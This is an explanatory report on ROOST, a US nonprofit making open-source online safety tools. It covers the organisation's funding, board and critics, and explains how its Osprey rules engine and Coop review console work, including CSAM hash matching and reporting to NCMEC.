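# ROOST (Robust Open Online Safety Tools): its tools, funding, leadership and reception

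## How ROOST was founded, funded, governed and received

ROOST (Robust Open Online Safety Tools) is a US nonprofit that develops free, open-source software to protect people on online platforms and AI services. It launched on 10 February 2025 at the AI Action Summit in Paris, with backing from Google, OpenAI, Discord, Roblox, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and several foundations. ROOST maintains two main tools, Osprey and Coop, and runs the ROOST Model Community for sharing open safety models and advice on using them.

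ROOST works in trust and safety, the field concerned with protecting a platform's users from abuse such as spam, fraud, harassment and child exploitation. Its first priority was child sexual abuse material (CSAM), meaning images, video or other content depicting the sexual abuse of children. In the United States, platforms report CSAM to the CyberTipline of the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC). Bloomberg's *Roblox Joins Tech Companies in New Fund to Protect Kids Online* (2025) cited NCMEC figures in which reports of suspected child exploitation rose 12% from 2022 to 2023. Reports involving Roblox and Discord, two of ROOST's founding companies, rose 348% and 100% respectively. Both companies clearly had a problem of their own, but the figures do not measure how much abuse itself grew, because better detection accounts for part of the overall rise.

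In *Stop Reinventing in Isolation*, a talk for the open-source conference FOSDEM, Blaede and Bertucio explain the job by asking listeners to imagine a world where cats are evil. A platform there has to find and block talk about cats, stop photos of cats from spreading, and adapt as cat-related harms change. ROOST divides such work into detection, investigation, review and enforcement (DIRE). Detection finds the photos and discussions, investigation looks for the accounts and patterns behind them, review assesses what detection has flagged, and enforcement carries out the decision, for instance by removing a post or suspending an account.

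Each stage has its own software. Hash matching compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of material already identified as abusive, so it can find only known material. A classifier is a model that estimates how likely content is to belong to a category. It can assess content never seen before, but it produces both false positives and false negatives. A rules engine checks each event on a platform against human-written rules and triggers a response when one matches. Human moderators use a review console to see flagged content and decide what to do with it. ROOST's own programs are self-hosted, which means that an organisation runs them on infrastructure it controls.

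ROOST's backers often call its work "AI safety". ROOST protects people from harmful content and misuse. It does not work on alignment, the attempt to make a model's goals match what its developers intend, which is what AI researchers frequently mean by the phrase. AI is relevant to ROOST because people use it to produce abuse material and run scams, chatbots have users who need protecting, and models can help with detection. Mozilla's launch post, *ROOST*, gives the example of removing CSAM from AI datasets and models. Mozilla contrasted this practical work with the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, where, in its account, governments and large AI labs had concentrated on existential risks and proposed limits on open-source AI.

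### Smyte and the case for shared tools

In 2018 Twitter bought Smyte, a four-year-old company that sold trust and safety as a service. Customers such as Zendesk, Indiegogo and GoFundMe used its system to scan user uploads for abuse, harassment and spam. Twitter cut off their access 30 minutes after announcing the purchase, Casey Newton recalled in Platformer's *An overdue idea for making the internet safer just got the funding it needs* (2025).

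Discord, the chat service, was one of them. It had to build a replacement from scratch, and its chief legal officer, Clint Smith, told Newton that Snap, Reddit and others had already built the same things, each as private code. Juliet Shen had managed safety products at Snap, Grindr and Google before joining ROOST. Engineers and product managers she interviewed for the project told her that people built the same safety tool at one company after another, and often had to leave it half-finished when they changed teams.

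A few shared tools already existed, including Microsoft's PhotoDNA for recognising CSAM and Meta's Hasher-Matcher-Actioner for finding copies of violating posts. But a task force of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, consulted about fifty trust and safety professionals and concluded in *Building Open Trust and Safety Tools* that the area was ready for collective investment. It argued that more openly available tools could lower the barriers for small and medium-sized organisations.

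ROOST's supporters compare this with cybersecurity. In the 1980s and early 1990s, most companies wrote their own security software. Linux, a free operating system that anyone could modify, came next, followed by open tools such as Snort, which detects network intrusions, and OpenSSL, which encrypts data in transit. Attackers could read that code too, but Newton argues that it made people safer because more readers found flaws sooner, fixes arrived faster and the low price brought in more users.

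The comparison is imperfect because a patch closes a security hole, whereas a spammer who learns what a platform looks for can reword the message. ROOST addressed this worry in *Open by Design*, a November 2025 post, by saying that the public code only handles detecting, labelling and routing, and does not reveal the signals a particular platform relies on. That is a good answer for a rules engine, since each platform can keep its rules private, but a weaker one for an open detection model, which an abuser can download and test in private until something gets through.

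### From Columbia University to Paris

ROOST grew out of research at the Institute of Global Politics, part of Columbia University's School of International and Public Affairs. Camille François, a professor at the school who had worked on online harms at Google, Niantic and the analysis firm Graphika, led the institute's technology initiative with Nobel Peace Prize laureate Maria Ressa. Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, gave the research a small seed grant.

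The politics of open-source AI also shaped ROOST. Before the Bletchley Park summit, Mozilla worked with François and Columbia on an open letter arguing that openness makes AI safer, which more than 1,800 people signed. This led to a series of meetings called the Columbia Convenings. The second, in December 2024, brought together over 45 experts and builders, and Mozilla credits it with helping to set some of ROOST's priorities. In *Launching ROOST*, her letter of thanks, François writes that Eric Schmidt's staff helped turn the exploratory work into a nonprofit within a few months. Columbia SIPA (2025) announced that ROOST would operate independently but keep close ties with the university.

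At its launch, ROOST promised tools to detect, review and report CSAM, safety systems that use large language models, and easier versions of core safety technology, with engineers to help organisations install them. Most of its tools in the first year began as other companies' products. Discord donated Osprey, a rules engine it had built for itself. In July 2025, ROOST bought the technology of a startup called Cove, which it rebuilt as Coop, according to its *Coop is now a Digital Public Good* (2026).

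### Who pays

ROOST's launch release, *Leading Technology Companies and Foundations Back New Initiative* (2025), put the money raised at "more than $27 million" for the first four years of operations. François gave the figure as $28 million shortly afterwards, and Columbia SIPA gave it as "over $28 million" a week after the launch. Either figure comes to about $7 million a year.

ROOST has nine founding partners. Four are companies: Discord, Google, OpenAI and Roblox. Schmidt is a founding partner in his own name, and François's letter groups him with the Special Competitive Studies Project, which he chairs. The other four are the John S. and James L. Knight Foundation, the AI Collaborative, the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation and the Project Liberty Institute. A longer list of launch partners includes Mozilla, Microsoft, GitHub, Hugging Face, Bluesky, Wikimedia, the Matrix Foundation and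 the Center for Democracy and Technology. Cinder, which sells safety software, also joined, reasoning that online safety, like cybersecurity, needs both vendors and open-source products.

How much each of them gave is not public. There is no readily findable tax return under ROOST's employer identification number, 33-3305434, or later grant with a stated amount. A return would show total income and spending, but it might not show how much each funder gave, because US public charities can withhold their donors' names. Private foundations have to list their grants in their own returns, but companies do not. For now, an outsider cannot tell whether the four companies supply most of the budget or a small part of it, which matters when judging their influence.

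### Staff, board and committee

François is president and chief executive. Shen, the head of product, was Snapchat's first trust and safety product manager and helped incubate ROOST at Columbia. In July 2025, ROOST hired Anne Bertucio, who had run Google's Open Source Programs Office, as chief operating officer, and Vinay Rao, previously head of safeguards at the AI company Anthropic, as chief technology officer.

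Rao's present position is uncertain. In June 2026, ROOST's *Meet Our Team* listed him as chief technology officer, directly after Shen. The November 2026 version lists Cassidy James Blaede, the community manager, directly after Shen. None of the headlines on ROOST's blog that month announced a departure.

Smith, Discord's chief legal officer, has led the board since the launch, at first as chair. In December 2025 François announced seven further directors:

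- Angela Lungati, executive director of Ushahidi, a nonprofit that makes open-source technology
- Audrey Tang, Taiwan's founding minister of digital affairs
- Jamil Jaffer, a venture partner at Paladin Capital
- Mark Surman, president of Mozilla
- Megan Smith, a former US chief technology officer and former Google vice president
- Niki Christoff, a communications strategist
- Vincent Courson, who works on child safety at Google

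By June 2026, Clint Smith and Eli Sugarman of the Hewlett Foundation co-chaired ROOST's ten-member board, which also included François. ROOST added three more directors later that year, including Ressa.

In December 2025, ROOST introduced a separate Technical Design Committee, along with a first draft of its short-term roadmap. In June 2026, its co-chairs were Rao and Naren Koneru, who leads safety engineering at Roblox. The other six members were Hailey Elizabeth of Discord, Sam Toizer of OpenAI, Tom Thorley of GitHub, Shu Lei of the payment services Cash App and Afterpay, the open-source engineer Tim Pepper, and Rebecca Portnoff, a specialist in AI and child safety. When ROOST introduced the committee, Elizabeth was still at Bluesky and Portnoff was still at Thorn, a child-protection nonprofit.

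The four founding companies therefore have a presence in ROOST's governance and in its products. The seats below are those of June 2026.

| Company | Board | Technical Design Committee | Technology given or connected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discord | Clint Smith, co-chair | Hailey Elizabeth | Osprey |
| Google | Vincent Courson | none | Content Safety API, which works with Coop |
| Roblox | none | Naren Koneru, co-chair | Several open safety models, including Sentinel |
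| OpenAI | none | Sam Toizer | gpt-oss-safeguard, and a CSAM classifier that works with Coop |

### Reception

Newton's article was the most influential piece of launch coverage, and it was favorable. After two years of layoffs in safety teams and Meta's retreat from some automated moderation, Newton thought ROOST might begin to reverse the decline and "could well succeed". The article also noted that many social platforms had not joined, including Meta, Reddit and Snap. Their absence matters because Smith had named two of the three as owners of the private tools that Discord wished it could have shared.

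ROOST's press page attributes to Platformer a full sentence about ROOST's "potential to revolutionize trust and safety", which is stronger praise than Newton's phrase, "a bid to revolutionize" the field. The sentence on the page is much closer to François's paraphrase in her letter. In June 2026, the page consisted almost entirely of reports from the days around the launch. Journalists covered the announcement widely and seem to have paid far less attention to the software.

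Civil-society groups mostly responded favourably, though several of the supporters had a stake in ROOST. Mozilla, for example, had paid for early research, and its president later joined the board. OpenUK, which promotes open technology in Britain, was also enthusiastic. Its chief executive, Amanda Brock, told Tech.eu's *New ROOST initiative launches at Paris AI Summit* that open-source tools were the only plausible route to safety that still allowed innovation, and contrasted them with the EU's "cumbersome and complex AI Act". Not all of ROOST's partners see tools as a substitute for law, and Bluesky welcomed them partly because they would help small platforms meet regulatory requirements.

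Khan (2025), writing for the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, supported ROOST in *ROOST Reminds Us Why Open Source Tools Matter* and stressed that each platform would keep control of its own policies. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights group, also backed the project. In a post on ROOST's site, it argued that many existing tools are closed or too expensive, but warned that opening them up does not make moderation less prone to error.

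The fullest published criticism, Aram Zucker-Scharff's *Roost Must Prove Itself Good. That's a Reasonable Request* (2025), appeared a day after the launch. Zucker-Scharff reviewed the founding companies' records, noting that Jigsaw, Google's own unit for such tools, had cut staff, that Roblox had been accused of exploiting children, and that Discord had hired safety staff only after far-right organisers used it to plan the Unite the Right rally. Companies with that history, Zucker-Scharff argued, could use ROOST to launder their reputations or to shield themselves from liability for failures they could afford to fix themselves. Zucker-Scharff also doubted that automated moderation of huge platforms was the right goal, and suggested spending the money on small communities or well-paid human moderators. The post quotes the AI researcher Timnit Gebru's reaction to the launch, "Satire is dead.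 Truly." It also quotes a Bluesky adviser's retort that no sizeable social space could manage without AI moderation tools.

Much of this criticism concerns motives, which nobody outside the companies can check, and the post came out before ROOST had released any software. Some of its concerns can now be checked. Zucker-Scharff feared that OpenAI's involvement would push costly generative models into jobs that smaller, specialised ones do better. ROOST has promoted language models heavily, some of them small, but in its roadmap it also commits to keeping versions of its tools without AI features available. Zucker-Scharff also feared that users of the free tools would end up paying one of the funders for computing. Organisations that host the tools themselves can choose where to run them, though they still have to pay for the machines. Zucker-Scharff acknowledged that ROOST had capable leaders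 and some admirable partners, and might yet prove itself.

ROOST most needs to persuade developers of small platforms, but evidence of their response is limited and comes from ROOST itself. At a 2026 gathering of people who build the fediverse, a network of independently run social media servers, only two of about thirty people in one room raised their hands when the subject of trust and safety came up. Later at the event, according to ROOST's *Trust & Safety Across the Fediverse*, a panellist recommended ROOST's projects as a way to cope with growth.

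### How independent is ROOST of its funders?

François says ROOST "is not a corporate membership organization". Its case for independence depends on open licences, a mixed board and the absence of content rules, and these do not all protect against the same thing.

The licences address what happened to Smyte's customers, because anyone who has a copy of Osprey or Coop can keep running and changing it, whatever Discord or ROOST decides later. But most small users still depend on ROOST's staff and priorities for future development, since a tool needs maintenance and a community before it becomes reliable, as ROOST argues in *Releasing and consuming open source*. The licences also don't cover some of the detection services that plug into Coop. OpenAI's CSAM classifier, for example, is free only for organisations that apply and are approved, according to ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children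 with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026). A company that grants access can presumably also end it, so a platform that builds its detection around such a service takes on a little of the risk that Smyte's customers ran.

In *ROOST Welcomes Inaugural Board of Directors to Guide Mission and Long-Term Governance*, François says the board will "anchor the organization's independence". Employees of the founding companies held only two of the ten seats in June 2026, although one of them was a co-chair. Some of the other directors have looser ties. François's letter thanks Tang among the people at the Project Liberty Institute, a founding partner, and Jaffer's firm invests in trust and safety companies, some of which could end up competing with free software. The announcement contains no rule on when directors must step aside from decisions about their employers' products. Company influence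 is stronger on the technical committee, where founding companies held three of the eight seats. François had already promised Roblox a co-chair's role in technical governance in the launch letter.

ROOST writes no content rules, so a funder cannot use it to dictate what other platforms allow. This works well for a rules engine or a review console, which are empty until a platform fills them. Classifiers are less neutral. A model that Roblox trained to recognise abuse in voice chat applies Roblox's definition of abuse unless the user retrains it. Some newer models in the ROOST Model Community partly avoid this problem by taking the platform's own policy as input.

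None of these safeguards applies to the budget. The launch money covers four years, to early 2029, and the organisations that gave it are the obvious candidates to renew it. No funder has publicly been seen to overrule ROOST, but ROOST has not yet had to publish anything that would embarrass one. That could change with a study that began on 10 November 2026, in which Portnoff is to assess gaps in the accuracy of CSAM detection tools. ROOST calls the research independent, though Portnoff was on its technical committee in June. Google and OpenAI both supply such tools, and if the study covers them, ROOST will have to decide how plainly to report any failures it finds.

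## Osprey: the engine that checks events against safety rules

Osprey is the rules engine that Discord built to fight spam, bots and other abuse on its own service. After checking an event, such as a login or a new post, it can return an answer, tag the account or trigger another response. It also stores the results for staff to search, which is why ROOST classifies it as an investigation tool in its DIRE scheme.

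According to Miller and Ayu's *Osprey*, Discord's technical account of the tool, five engineers spent months separating it from the company's internal systems, which had to keep running throughout. ROOST announced Osprey on 21 July 2025. A first version followed in October, and ROOST released version 1.0 under the open Apache 2 licence on 28 January 2026. Discord has since brought the public version back into its own systems, according to ROOST's *Introducing Osprey V1.0*.

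### One login, from start to finish

When someone tries to log in, the platform describes the attempt in JSON, a common text format for structured data. Discord calls this record an action. In its published example, the action is named `user_login_attempted` and includes the user's account number, username, email address and IP address.

If the platform needs an answer before it lets the user in, it sends Osprey a direct request and waits. Otherwise, it can put the action in a message queue for Osprey to process in turn. Both kinds of action can go through the coordinator, a program that distributes them among workers and can put direct requests first when traffic surges. A small site can skip the coordinator and send actions straight to a worker.

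Each worker has its own copy of the rules. In the example, the first lines of the rule file extract two values from the JSON, the account number (`UserId`) and the email address (`UserEmail`). Both are features, named values that rules can use and investigators can search for later. `UserId` is also an entity, a feature that represents something lasting, such as a user or an IP address, and can have labels.

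The rule `UserIsDaffy` is true when `UserEmail` equals `despicable@example.com`, the address of a known spammer. A rule does nothing on its own, so a separate `WhenRules` block connects it to two effects. `LabelAdd` attaches the label `spammer` to the account, and `DeclareVerdict` sets the verdict to `reject`. Once the worker has run all the rules, it passes the results to output sinks, which are pieces of code that apply or store them. The verdict goes back to the login service, and the platform's own code has to act on it, because Osprey does not block the login itself.

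The label is still useful after the login. The rule matches only one email address, which the spammer can easily change. But the label is attached to the account number, so a second rule that checks for `spammer` will still catch the account. A spammer who opens a new account with a new address escapes both rules.

One output sink sends the results to Kafka, a system for passing streams of data between programs. They then go to Druid, a database built for fast searches of very large numbers of events, which investigators search through Osprey's web interface. They might look up the spammer's IP address, find forty other accounts that used it that afternoon, and write a new rule to deal with them. Searches can go back three months or more, and charts show sudden jumps in activity, according to ROOST's *Osprey User Interface Guide*. Staff can also label all the entities in a set of results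 at once. ROOST warns that this "can be dangerous if there's a false positive", so the interface shows how many entities the label will affect, and staff must give a reason.

### How people write and change the rules

Discord called its rule language SML, for Some Made-up Language, and based it on Python so that people with little technical knowledge could use it. *Osprey Rules*, the project's documentation from ROOST, describes SML as a restricted form of Python, but in a case study of Bluesky, ROOST (2026) calls it "SQL-inspired". SQL is the standard language for querying databases, and investigators also write their searches in SML, which may explain the comparison.

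Much of SML's power comes from user-defined functions, which engineers write in ordinary Python and rule writers call by name. Even `Rule` and `WhenRules` are functions of this kind. These functions can also supply Osprey with signals from classifiers. One of Discord's examples sends a link to a separate spam model and returns a score between 0 and 1. A rule writer could then act on any score above 0.9 without knowing how the model works. Osprey itself takes in text, IP addresses and the hashes of images and videos, as Blaede and Bertucio explain, so it needs other software to judge what a picture shows.

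Useful rules are usually less certain than the one about Daffy Duck. An example in ROOST's documentation flags a post if it is the author's first, contains a link and mentions at least one other user. Spammers post like this, but so does a newcomer who wants to show a friend a video. The example reports the post instead of banning its author, which seems right for such a loose rule.

If an event lacks a value that a rule depends on, Osprey normally skips that rule and any others that rely on it, instead of treating them as false. A rule with five conditions, one of them about an optional field, will therefore miss every event without that field unless the writer has allowed for its absence.

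Abuse changes quickly, so new rules have to take effect quickly. Discord distributes its rules through etcd, a store for settings that many machines share. Running workers pick up new rules from etcd without Osprey being redeployed. Etcd is optional in the public version because Discord did not want to force an extra component on everyone. Without it, Osprey loads its rules from files when it starts, so a change takes effect only after a restart.

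In version 1.0, every rule change needs a pull request, a proposed edit to the project's files that a colleague can check before it goes live. Getting a change approved can take longer than distributing it. ROOST watched analysts work at Discord and Bluesky and concluded that the pull request requirement slowed down people who don't normally work with code. Its 2026 roadmap included a way to manage rules without code and a "shadow mode" for testing a rule before it affects anyone.

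### What the figures from Discord and Bluesky measure

By December 2025, Discord was running the open-source version of Osprey. Discord's figures for that month show it handling about 400 million actions a day, of 204 types, with 2,288 rules. Miller and Ayu write that the average action triggers about 500 rules. This presumably means that Osprey evaluates that many, not that they all match, since most actions are harmless. The other rules are probably skipped because many apply only to certain types of action.

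Osprey handles 400 million actions a day, or about 4,600 a second. At 500 rules per action, that is roughly 2.3 million rule evaluations a second, the figure in the headline of InfoQ's *Discord Open Sources Osprey Safety Rules Engine* (2026).

Bluesky, a social network with about 39 million users in September 2025, is the best-documented adopter of Osprey outside Discord. Its previous rules engine, AutoMod, had no visual interface, and when analysts spotted a new pattern, they had to ask an engineer to write a rule for it in the Go programming language. For investigations, they used other companies' products, which limited them to preset fields. With Osprey, they can start an investigation from a particular IP address, which they could not search for directly before.

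One of the first rules Bluesky wanted was for catching accounts that sell T-shirts through spam. The rule is about 20 lines long and labels an account as a spammer if it is new, comes from a country on a high-risk list and uses a known spam domain. The domain is the strongest of these signals. Without it, the rule would label every new account from the listed countries as a spammer.

| | Discord, December 2025 | Bluesky, February 2026 |
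|---|---|---|
| Events a day | about 400 million | over 45 million |
| Average events a second | about 4,600 | about 520 |
| Peak events a second | not given | over 5,900 |
| Rules | 2,288 in total | 22 new ones a month, up from 13 |
| Enforcement actions a day | not given | over 100,000 |
| Who published the figures | Discord | ROOST |

Bluesky's peak was about eleven times its average, and its engineers reported no stability problems. ROOST estimates that the safety team saves about $70,000 a year on data storage, or roughly 70%.

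This is good evidence that Osprey can handle heavy traffic and that a company other than Discord can run it, but it doesn't show that the rules catch the right people. The 100,000 daily enforcement actions include any mistakes, and a careless rule would raise the number. Neither company has published an error rate for its rules, the share of decisions that users successfully appealed, or a before-and-after measure of how much spam people saw. ROOST treats the rise from 13 to 22 new rules a month as a sign of a more flexible and proactive response. It may be, but Bluesky's user base had also more than doubled in under a year, and a bigger network probably needs more rules whatever software it uses.

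The people who produced the figures also had reasons to want Osprey to look good. Discord was describing its own software. ROOST wrote the Bluesky study, and Chang's web version, *How Bluesky Transformed their Safety Operations with Osprey*, quotes enthusiastic but unnamed members of Bluesky's safety engineering team. The team's technical lead, Hailey Elizabeth, had joined ROOST's technical committee two months earlier, as Shen announced in *Introducing ROOST's Roadmap & Inaugural Technical Design Committee*. Shen also wrote that Osprey handles "hundreds of millions of events per day" at organisations like Bluesky, several times the figure in the case study. The case study's figure is more specific and probably more accurate for Bluesky.

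ROOST names one more user, Matrix, an open network of independently run chat servers, but it is unclear how far Matrix has adopted Osprey. When version 1.0 came out, the Matrix.org Foundation's head of trust and safety said the foundation was "delighted to use and to contribute to Osprey". Days later, the foundation's slides at FOSDEM listed Osprey among the tools it planned to explore. Blaede (2026) wrote in *ROOST at FOSDEM 2026* that the foundation had installed it in a staging environment, a separate system for testing. In October 2026, ROOST's home page, *Safety for Everyone*, still listed Matrix as a user alongside Bluesky and Discord, with no detail on whether Osprey had gone live on Matrix.

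### What an adopter has to supply

Discord released the Osprey engine with only a small set of simple functions. It kept back its rules and most of its functions, 99 of which were in use in December 2025 and many of which call other internal services. It also withheld some output sinks and its counter service, which depends heavily on its internal databases. Discord's *How ROOST is Advancing Online Safety*, a post by the chair of ROOST's board, says that the public release "isn't a stripped-down version" and that Discord runs the same tool, which is fair as a description of the engine.

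The missing counter matters because much abuse can only be detected by its volume. A rule can't distinguish a single direct message to a stranger from one of five hundred sent in an hour unless something keeps count. An adopter can include the count in each event it sends or build a counter. Labels also need a supporting service, but ROOST's introductory page, *Osprey*, points to a working example that adopters can copy. Discord has said it plans to release open versions of both services.

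Many of Discord's rules would have made little sense on another platform, but without them an adopter starts with almost no guidance on what counts as abuse. It has to decide what to look for, how certain to be before acting, and which mistakes it can tolerate. Bluesky had experienced analysts and existing rules to move to Osprey, but it still had to connect Osprey to its event stream, write its own functions, and build a receiver to carry out Osprey's decisions in its moderation console.

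*A collection of Osprey rules for ATProto* provides ready-made third-party rules for the protocol Bluesky runs on, but they need extra functions from the author's modified copy of Osprey.

Running Osprey also takes work. Following ROOST's *Setup Guide* starts a worker, the web interface and its supporting service, Kafka, Druid and a general-purpose database called Postgres. All of this can run on a laptop for testing, but Druid needs more computing resources as events accumulate. Blaede said that Osprey could be "overkill" for a small platform, which might do better to start with Coop. This means that the small platforms ROOST pitches its tools to are not the most natural users of Osprey, its best-tested tool.

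### Version 1.1.0 and language models

Version 1.1.0, released in mid-2026, mostly makes Osprey easier to work with. Shen explains in *Osprey 1.1.0* that investigators previously had to read the source code to see which rules were active. They now have a page that lists every rule, where it came from and how many others depend on it, and a second page that lists the available features. Osprey also records every rule evaluation for later audit and measures the delay between an event's arrival and a rule firing.

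These additions help a team find out whether a rule is working on time, but not whether it is right. A small experimental function that lets a rule check whether a user belongs to a chosen group may be more useful for judging that. A platform could enforce a rule against half of the matching accounts and compare the results with the other half, which would give some of the evidence that the Bluesky study lacks. The changes Shen describes do not include shadow mode.

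The new version also has an optional connection to large language models. ROOST wants investigators to be able to ask questions in plain language, because new teams need time to learn SML. It showed an early version of that interface at TrustCon, a trust and safety conference, but 1.1.0 contains only the groundwork for it. Platforms can connect a model from OpenAI, Anthropic or another supplier, or one they host themselves, and ROOST includes a working connection to Anthropic as an example.

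Some teams already use language models to search and write rules, according to ROOST's roadmap, and someone outside the core project has published *SML Rules Guide for AI Agents* to teach models the language. A model may write a search or rule that runs but means something slightly different from what the analyst asked for, and an analyst who cannot read SML may not notice. ROOST is keeping a check on rules, at least. It plans to let staff draft them in Osprey's interface, but a draft will have no effect until someone merges it into the live set.

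## Coop: the system for reviewing and reporting harmful content

Coop is ROOST's tool for human review, which is needed when a case isn't clear enough for Osprey's rules to settle. It sorts flagged content into queues, shows it to moderators in a review console, sends their decisions back to the platform and reports child sexual abuse material to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children. Coop also has its own rules engine, so a platform can use it without Osprey.

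### From Cove to Coop

Coop began as Cove, a moderation service that a startup ran for customers including Notion, which makes workplace software. According to ROOST (2025), philanthropic donors paid for the purchase of Cove's technology in July 2025, and the law firm Perkins Coie worked on the deal for free.

Cove had designed the code to run as a service that Cove itself managed, so ROOST had to adapt it before publishing it. ROOST's *Meet Coop V.0* describes several months of rebuilding. Cove kept its analytics in Snowflake, a commercial data warehouse, and depended on Amazon's cloud. ROOST added support for two open-source databases, ClickHouse and PostgreSQL, and replaced the Amazon services with a setup that runs on any ordinary server. It also removed the code for serving many customers from one installation and wrote instructions for people new to the code.

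ROOST released Coop v0 in February 2026 and version 1.0 in June. The early version used a lot of memory for a tool aimed at small teams. Alex Garnett, who writes developer documentation at Bluesky, recalled in Off Protocol's *Policy Without Tools Is Just Poetry* that it had needed 20 GB. Garnett installed 1.0 in its first week and said it needed about 8 GB, low enough to run on a rented server costing around $10 a month. Version 1.0 also let administrators change settings on screen that had previously required them to edit the database. ROOST called this version production-ready, though its November roadmap still included work on memory leaks and a simpler set of databases.

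### One reported post, from submission to removal

Suppose someone on a small social network offers fake concert tickets. When the post goes up, the platform sends it to Coop as an item, with details such as the author's account number. Coop then runs what ROOST's *Automated Routing & Enforcement* calls proactive rules. Each rule relies on signals. A signal scores one part of the item, such as its text, and the rule compares that score with a threshold. The score might come from a list of banned phrases, an outside service or the platform's own classifier. Phrase lists can also catch disguised spellings, such as "h3||0" for "hello".

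A platform might remove any post with a scam score above 0.95 and send any post above 0.7 to a moderator. Coop carries out every proactive rule that matches, so a post scoring 0.97 would trigger both actions unless the second rule had an upper limit. The ticket post scores 0.4, so it stays up.

Then another user reports it. The platform has to supply the report button, because ROOST does not build tools for end users. The report goes to a separate part of Coop, where routing rules assign it to a queue. Coop checks the rules in order and stops at the first match, so a broad rule near the top can divert cases that a later rule would have sent to a specialist queue. Reports that match no rule go to a default queue.

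Moderators review cases in queues, such as one for scams. According to ROOST's *Manual Review & Enforcement*, Coop never gives the same case to two people and serves the oldest case first. Urgent material therefore needs its own queue. For each case, the moderator sees the post, its author's account, the author's other posts and the platform's written policy. If the platform has set up the connection described in ROOST's *Partial Items API*, Coop also fetches the current version of the post, which helps when the author has edited it since the report.

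The moderator can ignore the report, move it to another queue or choose an action the platform has defined, such as deleting the post. Managers can hide some actions, for instance so that first-line reviewers can't issue permanent bans. If the moderator chooses deletion, Coop sends a webhook (an automatic message to a web address the platform has set up) that identifies the post, the action and the policy. The platform's own code then deletes the post. If that code fails, the post stays online. Better diagnosis of failed webhooks is among the improvements ROOST has yet to make.

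The decision can also add points to the strike score of the user who posted the content. In ROOST's examples, a serious violation adds 3 points, and a score of 20 leads to a ban. At that rate, the seventh serious violation would lead to a ban, provided the earlier strikes had not expired.

Connecting a platform to Coop takes engineering work. Garnett's main complaint about version 1.0 was that it had no ready-made way to feed in posts, and Shen agreed that this was what the setup guide was missing. Bluesky has since published instructions for sending records from its network directly to Coop.

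### Appeals, records and reviewers' wellbeing

If the ticket seller disputes the deletion, the platform can pass the appeal to Coop, which has a separate review process for appeals. An administrator has to turn this on first.

Coop logs every decision. Administrators can require reviewers to pick a policy and give a reason, and the server enforces both requirements, so a script can't bypass them. Most of the options in ROOST's *Organization Settings* are off by default, however. Platforms would do well to turn these two on, because a log without reasons is a poor basis for judging an appeal.

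The log also doesn't show whether reviewers were right. In February, ROOST planned to add quality checks, including "golden sets" (cases with agreed answers, used to test reviewers), but the checks were still listed as future work in November. Until they are added, platforms can use Coop to see how many cases their moderators close but have to measure accuracy another way.

Moderators may spend hours looking at violent or sexual images, and Coop has several settings to make this less distressing. It blurs images and videos by default. An image is clear only while the cursor is over it, and playing a video removes the blur. Coop can also show everything in grey and mute videos. Administrators choose the defaults, but each reviewer can override them. Shen also wants to add a short puzzle game similar to Tetris, arguing that such games can reduce the work's effect on mental health. Reviewers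 still have to look at an abusive image to classify it, although better automatic detection could mean fewer people see it.

### A suspected CSAM image, from detection to NCMEC

Coop detects known CSAM using Hasher-Matcher-Actioner (HMA), Meta's open-source hash-matching program, which ROOST now helps maintain. HMA runs beside Coop on the platform's own machines. By default, it checks NCMEC's hash list for new entries every five minutes, according to ROOST's *Hasher-Matcher-Actioner (HMA)*. Meta designed it to hold at least 10 million image hashes on one machine with less than 8 GB of memory.

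HMA fingerprints images with a method called PDQ. Ofcom's *Perceptual hashing technology* explains that PDQ treats the light and dark areas of a picture as a set of waves and calculates the hash from them. Resizing or recompressing the picture barely changes those waves, so an altered copy gets a very similar hash and still matches.

Matching is weaker for videos. ROOST's documentation lists MD5 as the method for them and says that known content will match "even if it's been slightly modified". That is true of PDQ, but MD5 is calculated from a file's exact bytes, so saving a video in another format gives it a completely different hash.

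Neither method can find new material, because a hash contains no information about what a picture shows. A new photograph or AI-generated image is not yet on any list, so finding it requires a classifier. Coop connects to Google's Content Safety API, which scores images by how likely they are to be CSAM. Since 16 November 2026, it has also connected to a classifier from OpenAI.

A platform's rule can send a new image to Coop's NCMEC queue if Google's classifier gives it a high score. A hash match, a user's report of CSAM or a moderator's decision to escalate a case can also lead there. Only administrators, moderator managers and child safety moderators can access this material. Coop identifies the user behind the image and gathers all the media linked to that account into a single case, according to ROOST's *Child Safety (NCMEC)*. NCMEC therefore gets one full report instead of many fragments,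 but the reviewer may also see many innocent pictures.

The reviewer chooses the type of incident, such as online enticement, and classifies each file by the child's apparent stage of development and by how explicit the content is. Further labels mark files that appear to be AI-generated, live-streamed or shared as a misguided joke. ROOST's *NCMEC CyberTipline* sets out what happens after the reviewer presses the submit button:

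1. Coop requests further details about the user from the platform, such as email and IP addresses.
2. It assembles the report and sends it to the CyberTipline, which returns a report number.
3. It uploads the files with their classifications, along with any relevant conversations.
4. It closes the report, saves a copy and sends the number to the platform, which can then preserve the evidence.

If a submission fails because of a network fault, Coop retries it up to ten times within 30 days. It also marks every file as viewed by the platform, which could be false if a reviewer rushes through a long case.

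Unless an administrator switches Coop to production mode, all its reports go to a test system, where NCMEC discards them. This default is sensible because a platform can lose its credentials for sending unapproved reports to the live system. But a platform that forgot to switch modes could file reports for weeks without anyone investigating them. Platforms must also preserve evidence themselves. US law can require them to keep reported material for a year, and Coop only sends a reminder.

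The request for further details in the first step is optional too. A platform that skips it will send little more than a user number and whatever it had already given Coop, which may be too little for an investigator to act on. In 2024, more than 8% of the technology industry's reports contained so little information that NCMEC could not work out where the offence had occurred or which police force should handle it. Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *How to Fix the Online Child Exploitation Reporting System* attributes poor reports partly to staff turnover and to executives who won't assign engineers to fill in the fields. Coop saves much of that effort, and version 1.0 adds IP addresses automatically where a platform has included them in its data, but someone at the platform still has to connect the other data.

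### What still depends on outside organisations

Anyone can install Coop without permission, but most of its child safety functions need an outside organisation's cooperation.

| Step | Outside organisation | What the platform needs from it |
|---|---|---|
| Matching known CSAM | NCMEC | Credentials for its list of hashes |
| Scoring new images | Google or OpenAI | Approval to use the classifier |
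| Checking text for grooming and other harms | OpenAI | A developer account, with limits on use |
| Human review | None | Nothing |
| Sending reports from Coop | NCMEC | Registration as a service provider, and separate credentials |

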